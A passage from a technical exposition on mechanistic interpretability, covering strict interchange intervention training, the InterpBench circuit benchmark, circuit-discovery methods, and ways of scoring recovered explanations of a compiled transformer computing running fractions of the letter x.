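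A more useful control is to run the same search with a program known to be wrong, as in the additions of 1 to 9. This is easy with compiled models, because anyone can write a false program like the one with `is_a` and check whether it passes the causal test.

Researchers can also require that the network use the variable in normal operation, but the effect of removing it again depends on the choice of coordinates. On `bos, x, a, c, x`, setting u to 0 while holding s fixed leaves the output unchanged. Setting u to 0 while holding s − u fixed changes the output to 1, 0, 0, 1/4, which makes `is_a` look necessary.

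Removing the whole plane, as in the addition experiment, avoids that choice, but in `frac_prevs` it also removes s, which the real calculation needs. Every output then drops to 0, so the false program appears to describe something essential. Replacing only the letter information that the embedding sends to Attn 2 is a better test here because it leaves the marks from MLP 1 intact. In a trained network, the same component may produce both directions, in which case there may be no separate connection to cut.

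## Training a network to follow the program strictly

Researchers can also use the causal test during training, adjusting a new network until it responds to interventions as the program does. They decide beforehand which component should hold which variable. This avoids a later search for an alignment map, the step that can match a network to a program it doesn't run. Geiger and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 as interchange intervention training (IIT). In *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues found a gap in IIT and proposed a stricter version, which they used to turn compiled models into transformers that look more like ordinary trained ones.

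### The interchange loss and what it misses

A loss is a number that measures a network's errors, and training reduces it by gradient descent. Let P be the program, N the network, V one of the program's variables and Π(V) the components assigned to it. Write swap(M, b, s, V) for the output of a model M on the input b when V has the value it takes on another input s. The IIT loss adds up, over many pairs of inputs,

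Loss( swap(P, b, s, V), swap(N, b, s, Π(V)) ).

The loss is squared error for numerical outputs and cross-entropy for categorical ones. For example, if V is `is_x` in `frac_prevs`, training moves the network's outputs towards the fractions that the program returns after the same swap.

These swaps change only assigned components, so training never tests what the unassigned ones do. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three nodes. Suppose node A, the only one in the circuit, holds 3x, the unassigned nodes B and C hold x and −x, and the output is A + B + C + 2. The table shows what happens when x is 1 and the swapped values come from a run where x is 4.

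| Node swapped | Network's output | Output the program requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| A | 14 | 14 |
| B | 8 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 5 |
| B and C | 5 | 5 |

The IIT loss covers only the first two kinds of run, and it is zero even though B and C both influence the output. A circuit-discovery method that reported B and C would describe the network correctly but be marked wrong against the reference answer.

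A single unassigned node could not go undetected in this way. If C did not exist, swapping B would leave A at its value for x = 1 and B at its value for x = 4. Running the network on x = 4 and swapping in A's value from x = 1 produces the same state, and the IIT loss already requires an output of 5 for that case.

Geiger and colleagues argued that an IIT loss of zero makes the program a constructive abstraction of the network, in Beckers and Halpern's sense. Gupta and colleagues give a counterexample on their project page, in which the loss is zero but one change to an unassigned unit flips the output. The IIT loss does not cover such changes, although Beckers and Halpern's definition does.

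### The strictness loss

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a second loss. It picks an unassigned node U, swaps in its value from another input, and compares the result with the correct output y_b for the original input:

Loss( y_b, swap(N, b, s, U) ).

In the 3x + 2 network, swapping B gives 8 instead of 5, a squared error of 9, so training now penalizes B's effect on the output. A third term, the behaviour loss, measures the network's error without any intervention.

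Strict training closes the gap only for values that come from real inputs, so the trained network might not meet Beckers and Halpern's full definition, which even the compiled `frac_prevs` fails to meet.

The two intervention losses also compete to some extent. In trials on four tasks, Gupta and colleagues got the best results when the strictness loss had half the weight of the others. At lower weights, unassigned nodes interfered more often, and at higher weights, the assigned nodes followed the program less well. They also tried freezing the weights outside the circuit and blocking gradients there, but neither worked as well.

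The original training swapped one unassigned node at a time. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, suspected that this could leave backups in place, with one unassigned head compensating whenever another is swapped. They instead include each unassigned node in the swap with a probability of 50%, so with two such nodes, each of the four combinations occurs a quarter of the time. Both single and joint swaps are useful. Swapping B alone exposes the cancellation in the 3x + 2 network, which swapping B and C together would hide. Two heads that back each other up are exposed only when both are swapped. Gupta and colleagues adopted the random subsets for their later models.

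### How InterpBench is built

InterpBench contains 86 models, 85 of which come from Tracr programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of those programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The remaining model completes sentences with the right name, using a simplified form of the circuit that researchers had found in GPT-2. The main evaluation uses 16 of the Tracr-based models.

The compiled model supplies the correct outputs, with and without interventions. Each of its MLPs corresponds to the MLP in the same layer of the new model, and each of its heads corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer. The new model has up to four heads per layer, while Tracr usually needs one or two. The strictly trained `frac_prevs` has eight heads and two MLP layers. Its circuit consists of the first MLP layer, which should compute `is_x`, and the third head of the second layer, which should average the marks.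 The other seven heads and the second MLP layer should do nothing.

Gupta and colleagues accepted each of the 16 models only after it scored 100% on both interchange intervention accuracy and strict interchange intervention accuracy, using validation inputs drawn at random from the task. The strict measure is how often swapping an unassigned node leaves the output unchanged. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor.

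Not all of the 69 later models meet this standard. One that counts how often each token occurs, for example, reached 99.92% on the first measure and 99.62% on the second. Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 more programs from TracrBench with the same procedure. One did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, leaving eight. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the early public models and concluded that some did not work as intended and others had memorised their task. They considered `frac_prevs` one of the five most robust.

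### Effects inside and outside the circuit

To check the result, Gupta and colleagues swapped each node's value and counted how often the output changed, treating a numerical output as changed if it moved by 0.05 or more. In the compiled models, nodes outside the circuit had little effect. With plain IIT, many of these nodes had large effects, even though the assigned nodes followed the program. Strict training reduced these effects. In 11 of the 16 strictly trained models, swapping any node in the circuit changed nearly every output. Across all 16, the largest effect of any node outside the circuit was 9% of outputs changed, in `frac_prevs`.

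Replacing one unassigned node with its mean gave similar results, but zeros did not, and neither did replacing all the unassigned nodes at once:

| Task | Largest effect of one outside node, swapped | Same, zeroed | Accuracy with all outside nodes at their means | Same, at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x (`frac_prevs`) | 9% | 43% | 0% | 13% |
| Bracket balance | 0% | 100% | 53% | 25% |
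| Removing consecutive duplicates | 0% | 7% | 83% | 53% |
| Detecting spam words | 0% | 10% | 100% | 99.5% |

Gupta and colleagues attribute the drops partly to how harsh it is to replace many activations at once, and partly to the narrow tolerance for numerical outputs. For `frac_prevs` with the outside nodes set to their means, accuracy rises to 29% with a tolerance of 0.1, 84% with 0.25 and 99% with 0.5. The last figure means little because every correct answer lies between 0 and 1, so a model that always returned 1/2 would do as well.

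Another possible explanation is the training method. These 16 models were trained to withstand a swap of one outside node at a time, so nothing in training prevented small errors from adding up over eight nodes. Either way, the two components in the `frac_prevs` reference cannot perform the task alone when the rest of the network is held at its mean.

Strictly trained weights look far more natural than Tracr's. For `frac_prevs`, Gupta and colleagues measured how far each model's weight distribution was from that of an ordinarily trained model, where 0 means identical. The compiled model scored 6.87, the strictly trained one 0.16 and the one trained with plain IIT 0.12.

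In another respect, strict training makes a model less natural. In GPT-2 small, swapping a head in the published name circuit changed the output only 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for heads outside it, and some heads outside the circuit had more effect than some inside. A strictly trained model has a much sharper boundary between the two groups, so finding that boundary is an easier test of a method than finding the one in GPT-2.

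### Which methods found the circuits

Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit-discovery methods on the 16 models and scored them by the area under the curve for connections. Earlier work had compared two of these methods, ACDC and Subnetwork Probing (SP), on compiled models. The new comparison included a variant of SP that selects connections instead of nodes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, and EAP-IG makes the estimate more reliable by averaging gradients over several steps.

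ACDC performed best overall, although its small lead over EAP-IG could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10). The connection-based SP was a close third, and the original SP was clearly worse than ACDC (p ≈ 0.0004). Plain EAP came last. On one task, which checks whether a word has an odd or even number of letters, every method except EAP beat ACDC.

Strict training itself may have influenced this order. The gradients in the trained models were very small, possibly because training continued until both accuracies reached 100%, and EAP and SP depend on gradients. Their low scores may therefore reflect how the benchmark was made as much as how well they would do on a language model. (The choice of reference circuit can also put methods in the wrong order.)

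*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same 16 models to test a method called CircuitLasso. On average, CircuitLasso reported 0.44 spurious connections per model and missed 1.90 real ones, while EAP-IG reported 0.54 and missed 1.65.

### What strict training leaves open

An unassigned node can still add a constant to the output. Suppose an unassigned head in `frac_prevs` adds 0.3 to every output and the circuit's head writes 0.3 too little. Replacing the unassigned head's output with its output on another input leaves the 0.3 unchanged, so both accuracies stay at 100%, but setting it to zero shifts every answer. Such a constant would explain why some unassigned nodes matter only when researchers zero them, though Gupta and colleagues also found a few nodes whose role they could not explain.

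Both accuracies are also measured only on inputs from the task's distribution. An unassigned head that is constant on those inputs may vary on others, where training does not constrain it.

Training compares outputs after replacing what a whole head or MLP layer writes, so it does not constrain the computation inside each component, such as which neurons are used or how a head divides the work between choosing positions and copying information. In the compiled `frac_prevs`, the marks affect only what the head copies, but a trained head could also use them to decide where to attend. Gupta and colleagues allow for this by merging a head's query, key and value into one node before scoring.

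Training also does not determine how a component stores its variable. An MLP layer that writes `not_x` satisfies the same losses as one that writes `is_x`, if the head reads it accordingly. In 14 of the 16 models the output is a category, so the numbers that produce it can vary as long as they yield the right category. Strict training therefore narrows down which components take part, but it does not identify a single program among those that pass the same interventions.

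The reference also reflects the compiler's decisions. When Tracr places an operation one layer later than necessary, the new network has to learn it in that later layer. In the reference circuit for the task of returning the input unchanged, swapping at least one component or replacing it with its mean had no effect, although zeroing it changed about a third of the outputs. The component is in the reference because the compiled model has a counterpart, and a method that left it out would score lower.

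### Training circuits into language models

*MIB* (2025) includes a strictly trained model for the name-completion task, so that researchers can count a circuit's right and wrong connections instead of relying only on how well it reproduces behaviour. The model has just six layers with four heads each, and training it took 70 hours on one H100, a powerful graphics processor. Gupta later wrote on the project page that such methods "don't scale". Checking every combination of unassigned nodes soon becomes impossible because each further node doubles the number of combinations. The eight unassigned nodes in `frac_prevs` already have 256.

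A less demanding approach starts with a language model that already performs the task. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains GPT-2 further to concentrate its name-completion behaviour in a smaller circuit, then tests the published account of that behaviour with interchange interventions. For the variable that specifies which name to avoid, accuracy rose from 0.645 in the unmodified model to 0.930. For the variable that produces the final name, it was 0.995 both before and after, so testing only the last step would have missed the improvement. The published account fits the new model better, but this is not evidence that it was the right account of the original model.

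### Reading roles off the source

Khan and colleagues had to add descriptions of what each component does by hand for AgenticInterpBench, the benchmark of 84 circuits on which they tested AI agents, because a list of components doesn't include this information. They used InterpBench's records to trace each trained component to the variable it should compute, read the RASP program, and assigned the component one of five roles and a short description.

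| Role | Component | Operation in RASP | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP layer | Elementwise, on one variable | 72 |
| Indicator | MLP layer | Elementwise, with a yes-or-no result | 15 |
| Combiner | MLP layer | Elementwise, on two or more variables | 33 |
| Aggregator | Attention head | `aggregate` or `selector_width` | 32 |
| Router | Attention head | Selection by position, then `aggregate` | 11 |

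The code alone does not always determine a component's role. Mappers and indicators come from the same RASP operation, so the annotator has to judge whether the result counts as a yes-or-no value. The averaging head in `frac_prevs` selects by position and then aggregates, which matches the table's entry for a router. Khan and colleagues call it an aggregator because it condenses several values into one instead of moving a value elsewhere. That choice is sensible, but it depends on their definitions rather than on the program.

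The agents received the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs, but not the program. Each agent observed a component, proposed a role for it and tested the proposal by intervening. Two language models graded the written descriptions against the reference, giving half credit for partly correct ones, and the lower of the two grades counted.

| Model behind the agent | Correct roles | Score for descriptions | Tasks identified |
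|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The role scores look better than they are, because labeling every MLP layer a mapper and every head an aggregator, without running anything, would get 104 of the 163 roles (64%) right. The description scores are more informative, and even the best agent earned little more than half the available credit on them.

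An agent can name the task correctly without finding the mechanism. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It intervened on the network in only 15, and in four it guessed from the examples without loading the model. It still identified as many tasks as the agent that had to test its hypotheses.

Two people who graded a sample of the descriptions agreed closely, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both could see the reference role and description, so their agreement shows that people can apply the reference consistently, but not that two people starting from the code would have written the same reference. They agreed much less, at 0.37, on whether an agent's proposed experiment tested its hypothesis.

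The program is a good description of the first MLP layer of `frac_prevs`. The agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 found that the layer's output differed by about 2.65 between x and other letters, but by only 0.04 to 0.07 among the others. Swapping the output for an x with that for another letter had 97% of the expected effect. The trained layer therefore marks x almost as cleanly as the compiled one, though it no longer gives a, b and c exactly the same value.

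The averaging head is less clear-cut. One agent wrote that it computes the running fraction by attending preferentially to the letter x. The grading example counts this as only partly correct because the true attention pattern is uniform over the earlier positions. The program does attend uniformly, but strict training never compares attention patterns. If the trained head gave each x 20% more weight than any other letter, its average would differ from the true fraction by at most 0.046, less than the 0.05 that Gupta and colleagues count as a change. Someone would have to measure the trained head's attention to find out whether the agent was wrong.

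## Scoring a recovered explanation when several are correct

The agent that described the averaging head in `frac_prevs` as favouring the letter x lost credit because the graders compared its answer with a single reference. It might have received full marks if they had checked only the head's output. Graders can compare the code, the outputs, the list of connections or the network's behaviour after an ablation, but each method either accepts some wrong explanations or rejects some right ones.

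### Identical code or identical outputs

*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* scores recovered programs by comparing both their code and their outputs with those of the true programs. The researchers trained their decompiler on about 533,000 randomly generated programs, most of them a few lines long, and tested it on 1,000 others. In one test the decompiler continued from the true code at each step, and in the other it continued from its own earlier output.

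| Recovered program | Given the true code so far | Given its own code so far |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the source | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Same outputs as the source | 41% | 73% |

The study's summary reports over 30% exact reproductions and over 70% functional equivalence, but these figures come from different tests. The second column matters more in practice, because someone who already had the true code would not need a decompiler. In that column, 47% of the programs produce the correct outputs but do not exactly match the true code.

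One recovered program contains `abs(x)` where the source has `x if x > 0 else 0`. The two expressions always agree here because `x` comes from `selector_width`, which is never negative. If `x` is categorical, they also compile to the same weights, so exact-match scoring penalises the decompiler for failing to recover information that the compiler discarded.

Partial credit for matching symbols does not solve this. In the first test, about 85% of the recovered programs had at least 90% of their symbols right, but a single wrong symbol can change what a program computes. If a decompiler writes `<` instead of `<=` in `frac_prevs`, each letter averages only the letters before it, and the output for `bos, x, a, c, x` changes from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3.

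Functional equivalence is too lenient a test for claims about mechanism. All six programs for detecting permutations give the same outputs, so a method that reported counting in a network that sorts would get full marks. Matching outputs are also common among random programs. In a sample of 10,000 from the decompiler's dataset, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5% had identical code.

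A third option is to compile the recovered program and compare its weights with the original ones, ignoring the order of the dimensions. This would accept `abs(x)` and reject counting in place of sorting. It is still too strict for relabellings, as four possible answers for `frac_prevs` show:

| Recovered program | Same code | Same weights | Same outputs | Describes the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
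| First two lines swapped | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complement, which averages `not_x` | No | No | Yes | Yes, with other labels |
| One minus the shares of a, b and c | No | No | Yes | No |
| `<` instead of `<=` | No | No | No | No |

The third program calculates a share for each of the other three letters and subtracts those shares from 1. Its outputs are always correct, but the network never computes those shares. None of the three automatic checks agrees with the last column in every row.

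### Overlap with a reference circuit

The usual scores for circuits compare the connections a method found with those in the reference. Precision is the share of found connections that are in the reference, recall is the share of reference connections that the method found, and the Jaccard index combines the two. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the Jaccard index, which it calls intersection over union, to define when a model has more than one circuit for a task. Two different circuits must both perform nearly as well as the full model, and the non-uniqueness is strong if they share few connections.

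In the small transformer with two interchangeable heads, a correct circuit can get less than a perfect score. Suppose the reference contains the connections from the first head to the MLP layer and from the MLP layer to the output. If a method finds the circuit through the second head instead, only the connection from the MLP layer to the output matches. Its precision and recall are both 1/2 and its Jaccard index is 1/3, although its circuit works just as well. If the reference lists both heads, either single-head circuit gets a recall of 2/3 because it leaves out the other head's connection, which it does not need.

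Scoring by overlap can also rank a broken circuit above a working one. With the head split into query, key and value, `frac_prevs` needs five connections. A circuit that lacks the connection from MLP 1 to the value has a Jaccard index of 4/5, but it returns 0 everywhere if the missing signal is set to zero. A circuit with all five connections and the 11 idle ones returns the right fractions, but its index is only 5/16.

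A benchmark could list every acceptable circuit and score a method against the closest one. This is easy when the only ambiguity is between two interchangeable heads, but impractical for larger networks, since even the tiny XOR network had 85 perfect circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest running a discovery method several times and keeping the connections that most runs select. That worked well for their copying task, but it can fail when a model has a true backup head. If half the runs choose the first head and half choose the second, neither has a majority, and the resulting circuit omits both.

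They also recommend testing each circuit under every condition before concluding that two circuits have different mechanisms. Their own version of this test could reliably detect accuracy differences only if they were at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Low overlap is therefore a reason to run a functional test, but passing the test doesn't rule out small differences.

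### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

A faithfulness score doesn't require a list of connections, so a circuit can score well even if the benchmark's designers didn't anticipate it. Geng and colleagues tested whether the score ranks circuits correctly. They used ten InterpBench models, each strictly trained to contain a known circuit, and four tasks for which researchers had already published circuits in ordinarily trained models.

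They made rival circuits by removing some components from each reference and adding the same number from outside it. The changes ranged from one component to 75% of the circuit, so the rivals varied in quality but not in size. Each circuit then received two scores:

- **Faithfulness** measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's on 100 prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The researchers calculated it with resampled values, means and zeros outside the circuit.
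- **Held-out behaviour** is the share of the full model's answers that the circuit reproduces on 100 other prompts, mistakes included. Here the researchers always used resampled values.

A pair of rival circuits counts as misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score has the worse held-out behaviour. The first three columns of figures give the misranking rates for these pairs, and the last compares each rival with the known reference.

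| InterpBench task | Resampled | Means | Zeros | Against the reference, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 1.5% | 8.2% | 8.4% | 11.7% |
| 97 | 4.5% | 9.9% | 18.2% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 25.1% | 36.7% |
| 82 | 1.4% | 3.9% | 23.9% | 9.4% |
| 111 | 3.0% | 7.7% | 70.2% | 77.2% |
| 45 | 0.9% | 5.0% | 11.9% | 11.7% |
| 58 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 39.9% | 35.0% |
| 93 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 70.1% | 71.7% |
| 103 | 2.9% | 3.5% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
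| 25 | 16.3% | 21.6% | 48.1% | 37.3% |

On task 93, the reference circuit reproduces 99.89% of the model's answers. Under zero ablation, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in most comparisons with the reference, and it reproduced on average 61 percentage points fewer answers.

In Task 97, faithfulness never misranked a pair that included the reference circuit, whichever replacement the researchers used, but it did misrank pairs of rivals. Someone who tested the score only by checking that it ranks the reference circuit first would have missed these errors.

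The figures for ablation with zeros need some caution because the held-out measure uses resampled values. Miller and colleagues argue that different ablations can test a circuit on different tasks, so part of the disagreement may come from the difference in ablation. The column for resampled values is the fairer test. Misranking is much rarer there and the loss is usually small, with a median of 0.52 percentage points across the InterpBench tasks, but nearly a quarter of the misrankings lose five points or more.

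The same happened with circuits found by four automated methods. With resampled values, faithfulness misranked 2.5% to 16.2% of pairs on InterpBench, depending on the method, and 13.2% to 24.4% on the ordinarily trained models. The average loss was at most 0.34 points on InterpBench and about 2 points on the other models. Two other common measures, based on differences in the scores or probabilities of right and wrong answers, failed about as often on the trained models.

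These circuits also show that the known reference need not be the best circuit of its size. On average, EAP-IG matched or beat the reference's held-out behaviour on all ten InterpBench tasks. One likely reason is that the converted references contain many connections of little use, which a search method can replace with more useful ones.

### Restoring the missing signals

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still run during an ablation, but they receive replaced signals from outside it and may respond in ways they never would in the intact model. On the usual input in `frac_prevs`, for example, cutting everything the embedding sends to Attn 2 gives an error of 0.10, while cutting only the positions gives 0.40, even though the second circuit keeps more of the real mechanism.

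To test this explanation, the researchers chose 100 misranked pairs of circuits that the automated methods had found. In each pair, the better circuit led by at least half a percentage point but ranked lower on faithfulness on both sets of prompts. The researchers then gave both circuits the intact model's signals on some connections outside them, leaving the circuits unchanged. They tried up to 50 selections of connections for each pair and counted a repair only if the same selection also corrected the ranking on the held-out prompts.

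This repaired 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that had been misranked with resampled values. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. These were typically the signals into a single component.

The experiment is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the wrong rankings. It does not provide a better score, because the researchers had to know which circuit was better before they could look for a repair, and a restored signal may supply information that the circuit could not compute itself. Geng and colleagues also point out that their held-out measure tests behaviour, and a circuit can reproduce every answer without being the mechanism the model uses.

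### Comparing families of networks

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* compares activations, rather than written explanations, to test whether two networks share an interpretation. The researchers make variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. They then check whether the network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are close if a linear transformation can turn each into the other with little error.

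If both networks have the same interpretation, the network's own variant should be closer only about half the time. If p is the share of comparisons in which it is closer, then

congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|.

Congruity is 1 when p is 1/2 and 0 when p is 1, meaning a network is always closer to its own variant. For the permutation programs, congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, which corresponds to a p of about 79%, and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, which corresponds to 99.5%. Networks made from the same program had significantly high congruity, as expected.

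The researchers also tried the measure on language models that complete a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

To score a recovered program with this method, someone could compile it, make variants of the compiled network, and compare them with variants of the network under study. Rotating the residual stream or changing a label from `is_x` to `not_x` would not lower the score. An explanation that named the wrong kind of sorting would get partial credit, which neither exact match nor functional equivalence can give sensibly.

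Congruity could make two networks that run the same program look different if they use different encodings, because a linear transformation can turn a one-hot vector into a number but not the number back into a one-hot vector. The variants also depend on researchers identifying the circuit correctly. If they mistake a working part for an idle one, changing it may change the interpretation. High congruity shows that two networks match, but not which of their steps a written explanation gets wrong.

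### Programs recovered from trained transformers

A network that learned its task from data has no source program, so an explanation of it has to be scored against the network itself. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start with an exact translation of the weights into a dialect of RASP. The translation works only if a linear step can replace layer normalisation, and it produces far too much code to read. The program for a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string has 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then remove whatever has little causal effect and replace learned matrices with simple named operations where they can, which reduces this program to three lines.

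Each program is judged by its match accuracy, the share of inputs on which it makes the same prediction as the network at every scored position. A decompilation succeeds if at least one program reaches 90%, and the shortest program that does is kept. This threshold is strict because every position must match. If an output has 100 positions and errors are independent, a program must match the network about 99.9% of the time at each position to reach 90%.

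The method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where a model could handle longer inputs than those it was trained on, and failed on the three where no model could. It also succeeded on nine of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) where models could handle longer inputs, and on none of the other three.

Match accuracy measures approximate functional equivalence, so by itself it is not evidence of mechanism. The evidence for mechanism is that the researchers derived every line of the program from particular heads and MLP layers. That link can weaken because they refit some operations and accept simpler replacements whenever the outputs still match.

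Choosing the shortest program also hides alternatives. Huang and colleagues report that different random seeds and different pressures towards short code can produce different, though often similar, programs. For copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats, they found one program that combines three symbols in an elementwise step and another that uses only selection and averaging.

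They regard a failed decompilation as a finding about the network, which may have no short program to recover, but they accept that the method can also miss a program that is there. A compiled model could help separate these two explanations because it is known to have a short program.

### Must there be one right explanation?

The choice of score depends partly on whether a network can have more than one right explanation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the field's open questions.

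#### One true mechanism

Many researchers write as though each network has a single structure to discover. A 2024 review by Bereska and Gavves refers to "the true, disentangled features", and Sharkey and colleagues (2025) describe the aim as "carving neural networks at their joints".

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a realist view of explanations. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand, and that an explanation's fit to a network is therefore well defined. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), adds that networks develop internal structures that compress information as they learn to generalise, and that good explanations compress observations too.

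This is evidence that an explanation can be wrong about a network, but not that only one can be right, since `frac_prevs` and its complement fit the same weights equally well. The XOR networks showed that a preference for short explanations doesn't settle which explanation is right. Méloux and colleagues also ask why anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more node.

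A realist can reply that the tests were too weak. Méloux and colleagues note that interchange intervention accuracy does not fully implement causal abstraction. Full causal abstraction would require an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify leaving out a component. Stricter criteria might rule out many of their thousands of explanations. Méloux and colleagues doubt that any criteria would always leave exactly one, and draw a comparison with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

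#### Several legitimate explanations

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition". In biology, a neuron's firing is a single step in one explanation and the result of ion channels opening and closing in another, and neither level is more real. They think the same holds for neural networks. For example, the number of features that one common method finds in a network depends on the method's settings. Treating this as a defect, as researchers often do, assumes that a single correct set of features exists.

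Bayat Makou and colleagues take a similar view of circuits, comparing interchangeable ones to degeneracy in living things, where different structures can do the same job.

Pluralism works well for explanations at different levels of detail but does not help when two explanations disagree at the same level. Méloux and colleagues counted only explanations that share a goal and a way of simplifying the network but name different algorithms or put the same one in different places. A pluralist can accept both `frac_prevs` and the shorter program that omits the marks. Also accepting the program that subtracts the shares of a, b and c would mean ignoring an experiment that contradicts that program.

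#### Usefulness

A third, pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues describe without fully adopting, accepts several explanations as long as each lets people predict or control the network, and gives up looking for a uniquely true one. Méloux and colleagues interpret the dispute over dormant pathways this way. One side objected that an alignment can misrepresent the mechanism, and the other side replied, in part, that it can still be used to predict and steer the model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues also want researchers to judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, so pluralism and pragmatism overlap.

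An explanation can be useful for one purpose and misleading for another. Any functionally equivalent program predicts the outputs of `frac_prevs`. But someone who wants the model to count a's as well as x's has to know that MLP 1 writes a single mark for each letter. If they relied on the program with three separate shares, they would look for quantities that the network does not have.

Barez and colleagues give a case with more at stake. Researchers often study a simpler stand-in for a language model, but the two may produce the same outputs in different ways. Finding no mechanism for deception in the stand-in therefore doesn't show that the original has none, so a useful explanation in such cases has to be right about the mechanism.

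### A scoring protocol for `frac_prevs`

A benchmark does not have to settle this dispute, but it does have to say which differences count. Here is one protocol for the compiled `frac_prevs` with the letters a, b, c and x:

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Inputs | All 256 sequences of four letters |
| Level of detail | One mark and one output for each letter |
| Where a variable may be | In what one component writes at one letter |
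| Allowed relabelling | Any reversible one that is the same at every letter |
| Agreement | All four outputs within 0.01, on every run |

The tolerance is safe because two different fractions at the same letter are always at least 1/4 apart. The location rule excludes the false program with `is_a` and `rest`, since `rest` mixes what the embedding writes with what MLP 1 writes. Because the rule refers to components, not axes, it still works if someone rotates the residual stream.

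An explanation then has to predict the network's output in three tests:

1. **Ordinary inputs.** The scorer runs all 256 sequences without any change.
2. **Intermediate values.** The scorer overwrites the variables that the explanation names. Four marks have 16 combinations, so there are 256 × 16 = 4,096 runs for `is_x`, and these cover every possible swap of one or more marks.
3. **Positions.** The scorer gives Attn 2 the four positions in each of their 24 orders, which makes 6,144 runs. Swapping positions between inputs of equal length would test nothing.

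Six possible answers show how the tests work together. One of them, "Letters or marks", adds a supposed backup to the program, so it counts an x if either the letter or its mark shows one. Another, "Fixed order", averages the marks up to each letter but ignores the position vectors.

| Explanation | Ordinary inputs | Intermediate values | Positions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source program | 256 of 256 | 4,096 of 4,096 | 6,144 of 6,144 | Correct |
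| Complement, as a relabelling | 256 of 256 | 4,096 of 4,096 | 6,144 of 6,144 | Correct |
| Letters straight to fractions | 256 of 256 | None named | 6,144 of 6,144 | Correct, less detailed |
| Letters or marks | 256 of 256 | 2,401 of 4,096 | 6,144 of 6,144 | Wrong |
| One minus the shares of a, b and c | 256 of 256 | 10,000 of 65,536 | 6,144 of 6,144 | Wrong |
| Fixed order | 256 of 256 | 4,096 of 4,096 | 2,358 of 6,144 | Wrong |

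The first column is the same for all of these explanations. The program with a backup fails whenever the scorer sets the mark of an x to 0. The program with three shares needs separate marks for a, b and c, which the scorer can look for only in the token dimensions. Those marks have 256 combinations, which gives 65,536 runs. The changes have no effect on the network, so it agrees with the program only when the new letters have an x in the same places as the old ones.

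The fixed-order program agrees on 38% of the position runs, but in 1,968 of those 2,358 matching runs the input contains either no x or only x's, so the order cannot matter. The protocol therefore requires agreement on every run instead of averaging across runs.

If the benchmark is only about how the output depends on the letters, the scorer should leave out the position test, and the fixed-order program becomes correct. The relabelling rule is a similar choice. It rejects "Attn 2 counts the x's so far", but a benchmark that allowed a different translation at each letter would have to accept that explanation.

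The scorer should neither reward nor penalize an explanation for including the fact that Attn 1 and MLP 2 do nothing. An explanation that assigns MLP 2 a function, such as subtracting from one, is wrong, and the scorer can show this by resampling the layer's output.

If a method returns a circuit instead of a program, the scorer can report how many of the five necessary connections the circuit includes and how many idle ones it adds. The circuit with all 16 connections then gets five out of five with 11 idle connections, and the circuit without the marks gets four out of five and fails the first test. Without the position test, only three connections are necessary: from the embedding to MLP 1, from MLP 1 to the head's value, and from the head to the output.
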